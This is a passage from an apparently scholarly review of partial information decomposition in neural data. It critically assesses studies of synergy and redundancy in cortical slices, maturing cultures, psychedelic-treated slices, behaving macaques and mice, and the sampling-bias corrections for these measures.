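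Faber and colleagues addressed the problem by repeating the analysis with the least redundancy possible. In this version, synergy is the joint transfer entropy minus the sum of the two single transfer entropies, or zero if the result is negative. The rich club still had more synergy, but the ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.8 (0.011 against 0.006). This is good evidence that the direction of the effect does not depend on I_min, although its size does.

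### Correlated senders

The neurons of a rich club are strongly connected to one another, so we might expect them to fire together. It is unclear whether that should help or hurt synergy. In Attneave and Barlow's theory, correlated activity is wasteful repetition, whereas many researchers who study brain rhythms think that synchrony helps neurons communicate. In *Correlated activity favors synergistic processing in local cortical networks in vitro*, Sherrill, Timme and colleagues (2020) tested the two views by measuring the mutual information between the two senders of each triad, as a percentage of the maximum that the neurons' entropies allow.

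At the three synaptic timescales, the senders were only weakly correlated, with a median of 0.8% of the maximum. Within that range, synergy increased with correlation, by about 38% for each doubling of the mutual information between the senders. As the researchers lengthened the time bins and delays in seven further steps, up to 3 seconds, the senders became more correlated and the relationship gradually reversed.

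| Centre of timescale | Median mutual information between senders, % of maximum | Rank correlation with synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| 11 ms | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 48 ms | 7 | 0.47 |
| 104 ms | 12 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| 225 ms | 16 | −0.43 |
| 1,044 ms | 22 | −0.96 |
| 2,250 ms | 25 | −1.00 |

The correlations are so close to 1 and −1 partly because the researchers sorted each network's triads into ten groups by sender correlation and compared the groups' medians. The values therefore measure how consistent the trend is, not how well sender correlation predicts the synergy of a single triad.

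Sherrill and colleagues explain the reversal by how fast joint transfer entropy and redundancy grew with sender correlation. At short timescales, joint transfer entropy rose about three times as fast as redundancy, which left more room for synergy. At the longest timescales, joint transfer entropy levelled off while redundancy kept rising. They suggest that both theories are right, one for weakly correlated neurons and the other for strongly correlated ones.

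Two problems weaken that conclusion. First, correlation and timescale changed together, so either could have caused the reversal, as the researchers acknowledge. The 48-millisecond data help a little because, within that single timescale, synergy rose until sender correlation reached about 7% of its maximum and then began to fall. Second, the fall at long timescales depends on the redundancy measure. With the least redundancy possible, synergy rose with sender correlation at both short and long timescales. Sherrill and colleagues attribute the rise at long timescales to the stricter formula, which kept only triads with a large amount of synergy.

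The result also does not settle the older argument about sensory coding, because Barlow's theory concerns information about the outside world and these cultures had no stimulus to encode.

### Recurrent connections, feedback and a change of sign

In the last of the four papers, *Partial information decomposition reveals that synergistic neural integration is greater downstream*, Sherrill, Timme and colleagues (2021) counted two kinds of connection within each triad beyond the two that define it. A recurrent connection runs from one sender to the other, and a feedback connection runs from the receiver back to a sender. A triad can have zero, one or two of each. About 70% of triads had neither kind.

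Mean normalised synergy rose with the number of recurrent connections, from 0.008 with none to 0.012 with one and 0.014 with two. It fell with the number of feedback connections, from 0.012 to 0.011 to 0.008. Triads with more recurrent than feedback connections made up 14% of all triads but accounted for 20% of the synergy. Triads with more feedback than recurrent connections were about as common but accounted for only 10%.

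The researchers then repeated the analysis without dividing by the receiver's entropy. Synergy in bits still rose with recurrent connections, although the effect was weaker and one of the two statistical tests was not significant. The relationship with feedback reversed, so more feedback now went with more synergy.

The reason is that receivers with more feedback connections had higher entropy. Suppose one receiver has entropy of 0.02 bits and synergy of 0.0002 bits, and a second has entropy of 0.04 bits and synergy of 0.0003 bits. The second has more synergy in bits but less as a share of its entropy, 0.75% compared with 1%. Both calculations are correct. The value in bits measures how much information about the receiver's next state is available only from the senders in combination, and the normalised value measures what fraction of the receiver's variability this information explains.

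Sherrill and colleagues prefer normalised synergy because it is easier to interpret and can be compared across neurons. But when they used regression to remove the influence of receiver entropy from the synergy in bits, feedback no longer had a significant effect. The effect also largely disappeared when they controlled for the strength of the connections from senders to receiver, which were weaker in triads with more feedback. Normalised synergy fell with feedback in 10 of the 15 networks that had enough triads to analyse individually, and rose in 3. The data do not support a general claim that feedback raises or lowers synergy.

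Recurrence did better on the same checks. It was positively related to synergy in all 15 of those networks, and the relationship remained after controlling for receiver entropy, sender entropy, mutual information between the senders and the strength of the connections to the receiver. The relationship disappeared only when the researchers also controlled for the strength of the recurrent connections, as one would expect if the number of these connections is a coarse measure of their strength.

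They also tried two other information measures. BROJA, a decomposition that starts from a definition of unique information instead of redundancy, gave the same pattern as I_min. Interaction information, which is synergy minus redundancy, showed no effect of recurrence, because redundancy also rose with recurrent connections and the difference between the two hardly changed.

Without a redundancy measure, the recurrence result shows only that senders with recurrent connections jointly predict more about the receiver, and that the balance between synergy and redundancy stays about the same. Concluding that synergy itself rises requires a PID measure. Agreement between I_min and BROJA makes that conclusion more credible, but both could be wrong. The rich-club result has somewhat firmer support because it also held when synergy was defined as the net balance with negative values set to zero.

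### Whether synergy deserves the name "computation"

The 2016 and 2019 papers call synergy "computation", and much of their interest comes from that word. Timme and colleagues argue that computing something non-trivial requires combining at least two pieces of information, whereas transmission only passes information along. Synergy is the part of the prediction that requires both senders, so it seems a natural measure of that combination. They acknowledge that other definitions of computation exist and do not claim theirs is the best. Under their definition, a neuron computes with the spikes of other neurons, not with facts about a stimulus.

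The identification works well for XOR, where the output depends entirely on the combination of inputs, but less well in other cases. A neuron that fires exactly when its one input is silent computes NOT, but it has no synergy because there is no second input to combine. Conversely, I_min can assign synergy to two senders whose contributions only add up.

The recordings also miss about 97% of the neurons under the array. If an unrecorded neuron combines the signals of two senders and passes the result to a recorded receiver, the triad will show synergy even though the receiver only copied its input. Synergy describes how well an observer can predict the receiver from the senders, and does not identify which cell combined the signals.

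Faber and colleagues provided some evidence that does not depend on information theory. For each neuron, they estimated how the probability of firing changes with input strength and checked whether an S-shaped curve fitted better than a straight line. A strongly curved response means that the neuron's output is not simply proportional to its input. The half of the neurons with the most curved responses had about three times as much synergy as the other half. These neurons made up 70% of the neurons in rich clubs and 42% of those outside. This supports a link between synergy and nonlinear responses, although neurons with strong inputs may cover more of their response curve, which would make curvature easier to detect.

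The later papers use more careful terms. The 2020 title refers to "synergistic processing" and the 2021 title to "synergistic neural integration", which Sherrill and colleagues describe as a proxy for one type of non-trivial computation. These terms fit the evidence better than "computation", which encourages larger claims. For example, the 2019 paper suggests that weaker rich clubs in Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and schizophrenia could mean less computation and so help explain patients' symptoms, an idea that cannot be tested in slices without input, behaviour or disease.

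### What agreement among the four papers proves

The four papers cite one another's results as consistent with their own, but their data are not independent, which limits how much this agreement adds. Timme and colleagues described 25 cortical recordings in 2014, with 7,735 neurons, an average of 309.4 per recording and a mean rate of 2.10 spikes a second. The 2016 paper gives identical figures and states that it uses the same data. The 2019, 2020 and 2021 papers each report 25 recordings with between 98 and 594 neurons and a median of 310. Faber and colleagues also say that an earlier study of rich clubs used the same data as theirs. In 2021, Sherrill and colleagues cite the 2014 paper and *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Multielectrode-Array Recording Depicts Functional Network Differences* (Ito, Yeh and colleagues, 2014) for the properties of their data set. Together, these statements and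 matching counts leave little doubt that the studies share recordings, though this conclusion does not rest on a file-by-file comparison.

The sample can also look larger than it is within a single paper. The 2019 and 2021 papers, and the short-timescale part of the 2020 paper, report tests on 75 networks, which are the 25 recordings analysed at three timescales. Neighbouring timescales overlap, and Timme and colleagues found in 2014 that, as expected from this overlap, pairs of neurons connected at one timescale were often connected at the next. A statistical test that treats the 75 networks as independent will therefore produce p-values that are too small.

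For the strongest results this makes little practical difference. The papers mostly use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether differences are consistently in one direction. If all 75 networks differ in the same direction, the test gives its maximum z-score, about 7.5, and a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The correlation between synergy and transfer entropy in the 2019 paper reaches that maximum. If all 25 recordings differ in the same direction, the z-score is about 4.4 and the p-value about 1 × 10⁻⁵, which is still very strong evidence.

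Pooling the three networks from each recording puts weaker results in more doubt. In the 2021 paper, triads with mostly feedback connections had less normalised synergy than triads with no extra connections (z = −2.61, p = 0.009). In the worst case, where the three networks carry no more evidence than one, the z-score would be about −1.5 and the effect would not be significant. The main rich-club and recurrence results do not depend on pooling, because the researchers found the same pattern at each timescale separately.

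The four findings may also overlap. A neuron with many strong outputs is likely to belong to the rich club, whose members connect to one another, so triads among them will tend to have recurrent connections and correlated senders. Sherrill and colleagues predicted in 2020 that rich-club neurons would be more correlated than others. Out-degree, rich-club membership, sender correlation and recurrence could all describe the same densely connected core. The 2021 controls suggest that recurrence adds something beyond the strength of a receiver's inputs, but none of the papers puts all four predictors into a single model.

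The agreement among the papers shows that high synergy goes with dense, strong connections in these slices under several ways of describing the connections, but it cannot show that other tissue behaves the same way. All 25 cultures came from the same cortical area in mice of the same age, and were prepared the same way and recorded with the same system. The cultures also have long bursts of activity, which researchers rarely see in an active intact brain. If these bursts inflate synergy among well-connected neurons, all four papers will contain the same error. The papers also share the jitter test, transfer entropy and I_min, so a bias in any of these would affect all four. Researchers can detect such problems with new recordings, such as the later ones from the cortex of behaving macaques, but not by reanalyzing the same ones.

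## Growing cultures and cultures given a drug

The slice studies compared neurons in tissue at a single stage. Three other studies followed cultured cortex as it changed. Two tracked a culture as it matured, and the third recorded cultures before, during and after exposure to a psychedelic drug. Such studies could in principle show what makes synergy rise or fall, but the neurons' overall activity also changed, and activity can alter synergy even when the connections stay the same.

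### Two cultures from one public archive

Both studies of maturing cultures used the same public archive. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns*, followed 58 cultures of rat cortex for about five weeks. They separated embryonic cortex into individual cells with an enzyme and grew the cells on arrays of 59 electrodes. Unlike organotypic slices, these "dissociated" cultures keep none of the cortex's layers, and the neurons must form all their connections in the dish.

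In the densest cultures, neurons began to fire after four or five days, and bursts that spanned the whole culture followed within a few more days. Firing increased for about three weeks and then levelled off, while bursts made up a growing share of it. The team did not sort the spikes by neuron, so both later studies compare electrodes.

*Multivariate information measures* (journal version 2014) analyses culture 2-2, and *Quantifying Information Modification in Developing Neural Networks via Partial Information Decomposition* (Wibral, Finn and colleagues, 2017) analyses culture 2-1. The two studies therefore use different recordings from the same archive. The first digit of each label appears to identify the batch of cells, which would make these sister cultures. Wagenaar and colleagues found that sisters differed from each other hardly more than one culture did from day to day, whereas different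 batches developed quite differently, so they urge researchers to use several batches. Two sisters provide little more evidence about cultures in general than one would.

### Synergy and redundancy together

For culture 2-2, the researchers divided eight recordings from day 4 to day 33 into 16-millisecond bins. They took every combination of two source electrodes and one target electrode, about 100,000 in all, and measured how well the sources' activity in one bin predicted whether the target would record a spike in the next bin. They computed PID with I_min alongside net synergy, ΔI and several older measures, and divided each value by the target's entropy.

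On day 4, the electrodes gave almost no information about one another. By day 7 they gave a lot, with slightly more redundancy than synergy. The total information then dropped before growing again towards day 33. Synergy exceeded redundancy from day 12 to day 31, but redundancy was clearly larger by day 33.

Net synergy showed the same shifts in balance, with large negative values on days 7 and 33. PID also revealed that many groups of electrodes had both synergy and redundancy in similar amounts, which cancel out in net synergy. The researchers list detecting both at once as a potential advantage of PID over other measures.

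However, a toy network in *Multivariate information measures* shows that I_min can produce this pattern from independent sources. Two senders fire independently, each in 2% of time bins. The receiver also fires spontaneously in 2% of bins, and each active sender has a further 10% chance of making it fire. Each sender provides 0.00306 bits of information about the receiver, and together they provide 0.00624 bits, almost exactly the sum. Yet I_min gives 0.00306 bits of redundancy and 0.00318 bits of synergy.

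BROJA would give the same values, because it assigns no unique information to two sources that have identical relationships with the target. The three mutual informations alone are consistent with any synergy from 0.00012 to 0.00318 bits. Similar amounts of synergy and redundancy in the culture could therefore simply mean that the two source electrodes were about equally informative.

The burst of information on day 7 also needs careful interpretation. In *Early lock-in of structured and specialised information flows during neural development*, Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues (2022) analysed longer recordings of culture 2-2 and found no significant transfer entropy on day 9. Average transfer entropy between electrodes then rose to about 0.02 bits per second on day 15 and 0.16 on day 21, and fell to 0.08 on day 33. Their estimator works directly with spike times instead of bins, which may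 explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the earlier analysis did not condition on the target's own past, so culture-wide bursts could raise its values even if no electrode influenced another.

### A rise and fall in synergy's share

Wibral and colleagues did include the target's past as one of the two sources. The other source was the recent past of a second electrode, and the target was whether the first electrode would record a spike in the next 8 milliseconds. They analysed recordings from days 7, 14, 21, 28 and 34, using 16 electrodes that became at least moderately active, which gave 240 ordered pairs. They used BROJA and divided each part by the joint information, so the four parts for each pair add up to 100%.

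In the first two recordings, most of the information was unique to the electrode's own past. Synergy's share then rose, but fell in the last recording. Redundancy's share jumped between days 14 and 21 and was the largest on days 28 and 34. This matches the growth of synchronised activity. No spike cascades spanned the culture in the first two recordings, but 7, 50 and 73 did in the next three. Permutation tests supported differences between ages, but neither this team nor the one that studied culture 2-2 reported its medians as numbers, so exact effect sizes can't be compared.

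The early shares are fractions of very small totals, since nearly all pairs had less than a thousandth of a bit of joint information on days 7 and 14. Wibral and colleagues did not test the shares against shuffled data. Short recordings tend to inflate information estimates through sampling bias. Each source consisted of three yes/no bins, so the two sources had 64 possible joint states, and half an hour contains 225,000 bins of 8 milliseconds. The resulting bias is up to 0.0002 bits by a standard approximation, which is a noticeable part of the early totals. Most of it would count as synergy, because a single source has only 8 states and therefore much less bias. By inflating early synergy, the bias would tend to hide a later rise rather than create one.

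The final fall is harder to interpret because synergy fell as a share of joint information, not necessarily in amount. Joint information grew as the culture matured, and if it doubles while synergy's share falls from 40% to 30%, the amount of synergy rises by half. The team plotted the amounts in bits but did not test them, because changes in the total affected them so strongly.

They attribute the falling share to bursts that made activity alike at all electrodes, possibly because the culture had no outside input. They also point out that synergy depends on a mechanism's inputs as well as on the mechanism itself. With independent, fair inputs, an AND gate has 0.5 bits of synergy and 0.311 bits of redundancy under BROJA. If the two inputs agree three times out of four, the same gate has 0.406 bits of synergy and 0.549 bits of redundancy. The falling share in the culture is therefore not evidence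 that the neurons became worse at combining signals. It also fits Sherrill and colleagues' finding in slices that synergy declined when senders were strongly correlated.

### The same connections at different firing rates

Firing rates can change synergy in a similar way. In the toy network above, this happens when every node's spontaneous firing doubles from 2% to 4% of bins while the connections stay the same.

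| Quantity | 2% spontaneous firing | 4% spontaneous firing |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's entropy, bits | 0.163 | 0.276 |
| Information from both senders, bits | 0.00624 | 0.00782 |
| Synergy, bits | 0.00318 | 0.00398 |
| Synergy, % of receiver's entropy | 1.95 | 1.44 |
| Synergy, % of joint information | 51 | 51 |

Synergy rises by a quarter in bits, falls by a quarter as a percentage of entropy, and does not change as a percentage of joint information. A researcher could report any of these results even if the senders still affected the receiver in the same way. Dividing by joint information works in this example, but the AND gate shows that it does not remove the effect of correlated inputs.

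Rising activity probably does not explain all the changes in maturing cultures. *Self-organization of neuronal dynamics by plasticity* (Levina, Priesemann and colleagues, 2019) reports that transfer entropy and information storage (how well a unit's past predicts its own next state) rose by more than the increase in firing rate could explain. *Self-organization of information processing in developing neuronal networks* (Priesemann, Lizier and colleagues, 2015) reports that both quantities also rose over four weeks in cultured mouse neurons. Neither study used PID, so neither shows whether synergy changes beyond what firing rates would produce.

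### Cortical slices exposed to DPT

Varley, Havert and colleagues (2024), in *The serotonergic psychedelic N,N-dipropyltryptamine alters information-processing dynamics*, tested DPT, a psychedelic closely related to DMT. They recorded 11 organotypic slices of rat cortex for three hours each. The first hour was a control with only the drug's solvent in the fluid. They added DPT for the second hour and washed it out before the third. For each receiving neuron, they identified a set of sending neurons whose past activity improved prediction of the receiver's next state. They then applied BROJA to each pair of senders and divided the synergy by the receiver's entropy.

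The entropy of the neurons' spiking rose by 0.32 standard deviations under the drug compared with the control hour. The team used entropy to measure activity. For neurons that are silent in most 1-millisecond bins, higher entropy means more frequent firing. Two earlier studies of a different psychedelic, DOI, found that it inhibited spiking, so the increase may not hold for psychedelics in general.

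The total transfer entropy into each neuron fell by 0.30 standard deviations, although the average number of incoming connections rose from 8.1 to 8.7. The drug therefore seemed to produce more but weaker connections. Synergy changed less, falling by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the control hour and 0.25 compared with the washout hour.

None of these four quantities differed significantly between the control and washout hours, so slow drift is an unlikely explanation. Handling alone would not easily explain why the changes reversed either, because Varley and colleagues flushed the fluid both before and after the drug hour. Handling is a concern because Wagenaar and colleagues found that just moving a young dissociated culture could make it burst for a minute or two, and they warned that researchers could mistake such disturbances for drug effects.

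It is much less clear that synergy still falls after correcting for the other changes. Dividing by entropy was meant to correct for firing rates, but in the toy network this division itself produces a fall when firing increases. It probably explains little of the fall here, because average log entropy rose by 0.28 while average log synergy, after the division, fell by 2.33. The loss of incoming information could explain more. Its logarithm fell by 1.36, which would account for more than half of the fall in synergy if synergy simply fell in proportion to total information. Varley and colleagues did not test synergy as a share of joint information, a correction that also matters for recordings from people.

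The logarithms are also a problem. Average log synergy in the control hour was −33, with a standard deviation of 16. In any commonly used base, −33 corresponds to about one ten-billionth of the receiver's entropy or less, far below what an hour of recording can measure. Many of the synergy values must have been effectively zero. The averages therefore depend heavily on which near-zero numbers the software happened to produce, and the 2.33 may reveal little about the neurons with measurable synergy.

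The p-values also overstate the evidence, because the researchers pooled neurons from all the slices into one sample. The experiment included only 11 independent tests of the drug, and they do not report in how many slices synergy fell. They call the synergy result tentative for other reasons, namely that another redundancy measure might change it and that they considered only pairs of senders. They published the spike times, so others could repeat the comparison slice by slice, using only neurons whose firing rates stayed about the same.

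### How far the three studies agree

In both maturing cultures, redundancy exceeded synergy at the end, after culture-wide bursts had come to dominate the activity. The teams used different redundancy measures, which makes the finding more credible. The timing differed, with redundancy already higher on day 28 in culture 2-1 but synergy still higher on day 31 in culture 2-2. Because the sources, bin widths and normalisations also differed, we can't tell whether the cultures themselves developed differently.

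The drug study does not extend this pattern. Synergy fell under DPT as activity increased, whereas in culture 2-1 synergy's share rose during weeks when activity was also increasing. The explanations for the falls in synergy are also nearly opposite. Wibral and colleagues attribute theirs to electrodes becoming too alike, while Varley and colleagues describe neurons becoming more independent. Both explanations are plausible, because a pair of sources can lose synergy either by duplicating each other or by losing influence on the target. The three studies do not establish a common direction of change, and a fall in synergy is ambiguous unless researchers also report the redundancy and the total information.

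## Monkeys reaching and mice listening: cortex in behaving animals

Cultures have no stimulus to respond to and no movement to control. Two studies published in 2023 applied PID to neurons in animals performing a task. The first, in macaques, measured how well some neurons predict another neuron's next state, as the slice studies had. The second, in mice, measured the information that pairs of neurons carried about a sound. Connected pairs had proportionally less synergy, which looks like the opposite of the slice results.

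### Three macaques grasping objects

*Information-processing dynamics in neural networks of macaque cerebral cortex reflect cognitive state* (Varley, Sporns and colleagues, 2023) studied three macaques during a delayed grasping task, in which the animal learns what to grasp and then must wait before moving. *Object vision to hand action in macaque parietal, premotor, and motor cortices*, an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, divided each trial into fixation, cue, planning, grasping and holding. The delay lets researchers compare the activity of the same neurons while the monkey turns what it sees into a plan, remembers the plan and carries it out.

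The team analysed neurons in AIP in parietal cortex, F5 in premotor cortex, and the primary motor cortex (M1). Neuroscientists usually think of visual information about an object as passing from AIP to F5 and then to M1, so feedback runs from M1 back towards AIP.

The slice studies had tested each pair of neurons separately. The macaque study used multivariate transfer entropy, which searches for a set of senders for each receiver and measures how much each sender helps predict the receiver beyond the receiver's own past and the other senders. Suppose neuron A drives B, and B drives C. A pairwise test may also report a connection from A to C, because A's past helps predict C. A multivariate test drops that connection if B's past already contains all the information A's past carries about C. It can also keep two senders that are informative only in combination. In a large network, however,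 no search can try every set of senders and every delay.

Neurons within each area predicted one another throughout the task, but prediction between areas depended on the phase. AIP and F5 predicted each other while the monkeys converted the cue into a plan. The team found no processing between areas during the memory period. During movement, processing involved all three areas and ran mainly in the feedback direction. The grasping conditions also differed in which neurons were connected, but not in the total amount of information.

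The memory result does not rule out communication between the areas, because electrodes sample a small fraction of the neurons in each area and the team may have missed the cells involved. Phases that differ in length or firing rate also provide different amounts of data, which affects how many weak connections reach significance. Still, the large changes between phases are a reason not to assume that a network inferred in one state describes the same neurons in another.

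Newman and colleagues note that the monkey networks, like those in cultures, had a rich club and higher synergy at neurons with many connections.

This replication uses fully independent data, recorded from intact brains of another species during behavior, so the link between synergy and well-connected neurons can't be only a product of the bursts in cultures. The multivariate method also makes the rich club more convincing, because pairwise tests can add indirect connections, like the one from A to C, that make a network look more densely connected than it is.

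The monkey and slice studies are only partly independent in method, however, because both use transfer entropy and PID with a neuron's next state as the target. Firing rates could therefore contribute to the link between connections and synergy in monkeys, as they could in slices. The multivariate search also tends to reject a sender that duplicates one it has already chosen, so the amounts of redundancy in the two kinds of study are not comparable.

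The macaque paper by Varley and colleagues shares no authors with the 2021 slice paper, but the teams are connected. Two of the macaque researchers were from Indiana University, where the slice studies were done, and three were from Göttingen. Varley also wrote the review with three of the slice paper's authors. The macaque study used only three animals, so it is also hard to know how much the pattern varies between monkeys.

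### A tone, a lick and 2,280 pairs of neurons

The mouse study, *Behavioural relevance of redundant and synergistic stimulus information between functionally connected neurons* (2023), reanalysed recordings from the primary auditory cortex. A mouse with its head held still heard a one-second tone and had to lick a waterspout if the tone was low (7 or 9.9 kHz) but not if it was high (14 or 19.8 kHz). Meanwhile, a microscope recorded calcium fluorescence in individual neurons 30 times a second, and the researchers used this signal to estimate when each neuron spiked.

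The researchers identified 475 neurons, out of about 2,800 in 34 sessions, that carried significant information about the tone and the mouse's choice. Twelve sessions had at least 20 such neurons, and from each they kept the 20 whose task information peaked earliest, which gave 240 neurons and 2,280 pairs. They used Granger causality, a linear relative of transfer entropy that needs less data, to look for connections and found them in only 85 pairs.

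For each neuron, they recorded whether it spiked during a third-of-a-second window placed where its task information peaked, so the two responses in a pair could come from different moments in the trial. They used the BROJA decomposition, with the tone (low or high) as the target. Because there were fewer incorrect trials than correct ones, they drew 100 random subsets of the correct trials, each as large as the set of incorrect trials, and averaged the results.

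| Average per pair | Connected, correct | Unconnected, correct | Connected, incorrect | Unconnected, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint information, bits | 0.402 | 0.386 | 0.123 | 0.130 |
| Redundancy, bits | 0.121 | 0.105 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Synergy, bits | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.053 | 0.063 |

On correct trials, redundancy made up 29.2% of the joint information in connected pairs and 26.2% in unconnected pairs, while synergy made up 23.9% in connected pairs and 26.1% in unconnected pairs. The difference between the groups is modest. Connected pairs had 0.016 bits more redundancy, about 2.6 standard errors, but the true uncertainty is larger than the standard error implies because many pairs share a neuron and all of them come from 12 sessions.

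The difference between correct and incorrect trials is much larger. When the mice made mistakes, joint information fell to about a third of its value on correct trials and redundancy to about a tenth, while synergy fell by less than half. On incorrect trials, redundancy made up about 10% of the joint information and synergy about 45%.

Redundancy fell on incorrect trials partly because each neuron carried less information, and redundancy cannot exceed what either neuron carries alone. The figures for unconnected pairs imply that an average neuron carried about 0.20 bits on correct trials and 0.04 bits on incorrect ones. This drop alone would have forced redundancy down from 0.105 bits to 0.04 or less. Redundancy fell to 0.01 bits, so the neurons also shared a smaller fraction of the information they individually carried.

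The researchers then trained a classifier on the 85 connected pairs to tell correct from incorrect behaviour. It was right 88% of the time using redundancy's share of the joint information and 68% using synergy's share. Using both shares together left accuracy at 88%.

Redundancy and synergy are properties of a whole set of trials, so each pair gave the classifier one data point for its correct trials and one for its incorrect trials. The 88% therefore measures how consistently pairs differ between the two sets, not how well individual choices can be predicted.

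The researchers suggest that redundancy helps the brain use information. If several neurons carry the same information, a later neuron can get it from any of them, whereas synergistic information requires a more complex readout. That is plausible, but the experiment's design allows another explanation. On correct trials, the mouse always licks in response to a low tone and never in response to a high one, so a neuron that responds to licking appears to carry information about the tone.

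Suppose a neuron is active on 20% of trials when there is neither a low tone nor a lick, and each of these raises that by 30 percentage points. On correct trials, the mouse licks only for low tones, so the neuron is active 80% of the time for low tones and 20% for high tones. Its activity then carries 0.278 bits about the tone if the two tones are equally common. On incorrect trials, the mouse licks only for high tones, so the neuron is active half the time for either tone and its activity carries no information about the tone, even though its response to sound has not changed.

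The researchers made this more likely by choosing neurons whose information about the tone overlapped with information about the choice. Mixed responses could explain part of the loss of information on incorrect trials, and perhaps part of the fall in redundancy, so the mice may have failed for some reason other than missing information.

### Why the mouse and culture results can both be right

In the slices, synergy increased when the two senders were connected or more correlated. In the mice, connected pairs had proportionally less synergy. But the target was a third neuron's next state in the slices and a sound in the mice.

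As in the imaginary recording of bars, changing the target can turn redundancy into synergy. Suppose low and high tones are equally common, and neurons A and B each identify the tone correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each gives 0.531 bits about the tone, and together they give 0.742 bits, so the net redundancy is 2 × 0.531 − 0.742 = 0.320 bits. Suppose a third neuron then fires whenever A and B disagree, which happens on 18% of trials. Neither A nor B alone helps predict the third neuron, but together they determine its response and give 0.680 bits about it, all of it synergy.

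No choice of redundancy measure would remove this difference, because it already appears in the ordinary mutual informations.

Timescale may also matter. Sherrill and colleagues found that synergy rose with sender correlation at delays of a few milliseconds but fell with it at delays of around a fifth of a second and longer. The mouse study used windows of a third of a second, so connected pairs might have shown less synergy even if the target had been a neuron's next state. Because the mouse study did not measure synergy about another neuron's activity, it neither confirms nor contradicts the slice results.

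Measuring information transfer between neurons does not reveal what the transferred information is about. Lorenz (2025), in *Multivariate information theoretic methods for the analysis of neural network function*, illustrates this with a simulated network of four nodes and two stimulus features. Transfer entropy correctly detected that the third node influenced the fourth, but the signal between them carried information about neither feature. A PID-based measure called feature-specific information transfer distinguished this connection from the ones that carried stimulus information.

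Lorenz also applied both measures to EEG recordings from people looking for faces in partly masked pictures. Transfer entropy ran in both directions between the hemispheres, but information about the left eye's visibility passed only from right to left, and information about the right eye's visibility only from left to right. The macaque study found that neurons in AIP and F5 predict one another, but its analysis did not include a stimulus or movement variable, so it does not show that the signals carry information about the object or the grip.

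### How too few trials create synergy

The mouse study had a limited number of trials, so its estimates are subject to the same sampling bias towards synergy as those from the maturing cultures. Researchers normally estimate probabilities by counting how often each response occurs with each stimulus. In a small sample, the counts for two stimuli differ by chance even if the neuron responds to both in the same way, and this difference is counted as mutual information. Averaging over many pairs of neurons doesn't remove the error, because it is nearly always upward.

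Suppose each of two neurons has four possible response levels, and an experimenter presents two stimuli over 200 trials. One neuron has 4 responses to count for each stimulus, so each combination occurs about 25 times. The pair has 16 joint responses for each stimulus, and each combination occurs only about 6 times. A standard approximation gives the resulting overestimate in bits:

bias ≈ (response patterns − 1) × (stimuli − 1) / (2 × trials × ln 2)

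| Recorded together | Response patterns | Overestimate with 200 trials, bits |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 4 | 0.011 |
| Two neurons | 16 | 0.054 |
| Three neurons | 64 | 0.227 |

If neither neuron responds to the stimulus, every part of the decomposition should be zero, but the joint information comes out at 0.054 bits and each neuron's own information at 0.011 bits. The difference between synergy and redundancy is then 0.054 − 2 × 0.011 = 0.032 bits for any redundancy measure. Redundancy cannot exceed 0.011 bits, so the spurious synergy is between 0.032 and 0.043 bits. The excess falls mainly on synergy because it is the part that depends on the joint responses, which are the hardest to sample.

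In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in simulations with BROJA, I_min and minimum mutual information (MMI). MMI is a simpler measure that sets redundancy equal to the information carried by the less informative neuron. The bias in synergy grows roughly with R², where R is the number of response levels per neuron, while the bias in redundancy grows at most with R. Measuring the neurons' responses more finely can therefore make an estimate of synergy worse. The bias is also larger when the neurons carry little information.

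This bias affects how far the mouse results can be trusted. The researchers subtracted each neuron's average information before the sound, and used equal numbers of correct and incorrect trials to compare them fairly. Using equal numbers makes the bias similar in both sets but does not remove it. With two response levels, two tones and 30 trials, for example, the approximation gives 0.024 to 0.048 bits of spurious synergy, which would be a large part of the 0.053 to 0.063 bits of synergy on incorrect trials. Removing the bias would mostly lower synergy, so the large fall in redundancy is much more reliable, as is the finding that redundancy exceeded synergy in connected pairs on correct trials.

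### Correcting the estimates

Neuroscientists have known about this bias in ordinary mutual information for decades. Panzeri and Treves (1996) proposed calculating it directly and subtracting it. Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, compared several later methods and recommended combining two of them. They found the combination accurate even with only as many trials per stimulus as there were possible responses, which would be 16 in the example with two neurons. But correcting the total information does not determine how much of the bias belongs to synergy.

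For PID with discrete responses, Lorenz and colleagues adapted two methods from that earlier work and combined them into a third. The first, extrapolation, repeats the calculation with half and then a quarter of the data, fits a curve to the results and estimates what an unlimited number of trials would give. If the true joint information were 0.100 bits and the bias followed the approximation exactly, the estimates would be 0.154 bits with 200 trials, 0.208 with 100 and 0.316 with 50. Extending the curve through those points to an unlimited number of trials would give 0.100.

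The second method shuffles the stimulus labels, which destroys any real relationship between stimuli and responses. Any information that remains must be bias, which the researcher subtracts from the estimate. This tends to remove too much, because the bias is larger when there is no real information. Extrapolation usually removes too little, so Lorenz and colleagues also tested a weighted combination of the two, with weights chosen to minimise the error in simulated data.

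All three methods worked well in simulations when the number of trials exceeded 4 × S × R², where S is the number of stimuli. By this rule, the example with four response levels and two stimuli needs 128 trials, so 200 is enough for a corrected estimate. The combined method was often accurate with fewer trials. With 512 trials and equal numbers of stimuli and response levels, its errors were small with up to six levels, whereas uncorrected estimates had small errors only with two.

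A correction whose weights were tuned on simulations may perform better on simulations than on real recordings, so tests on real recordings matter. In one such test, Lorenz and colleagues analysed magnetic recordings of brain activity from 30 people just before a picture appeared. The activity could not yet contain information about the picture, so the true synergy was zero. Uncorrected estimates with three brain areas as sources still showed substantial synergy, which all the corrections removed.

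In three sets of recordings from animals, correction hardly changed redundancy, but uncorrected synergy exceeded its corrected value by about 60%, 200% and 800%. The first set contained 6,209 pairs of neurons in mouse auditory cortex, with an average of 140 trials per session. Synergy was higher than redundancy in the uncorrected estimates, but lower after each correction. Lorenz's thesis cites a single source for this set and the data in the 2023 mouse study, so the neurons probably come from the same experiments.

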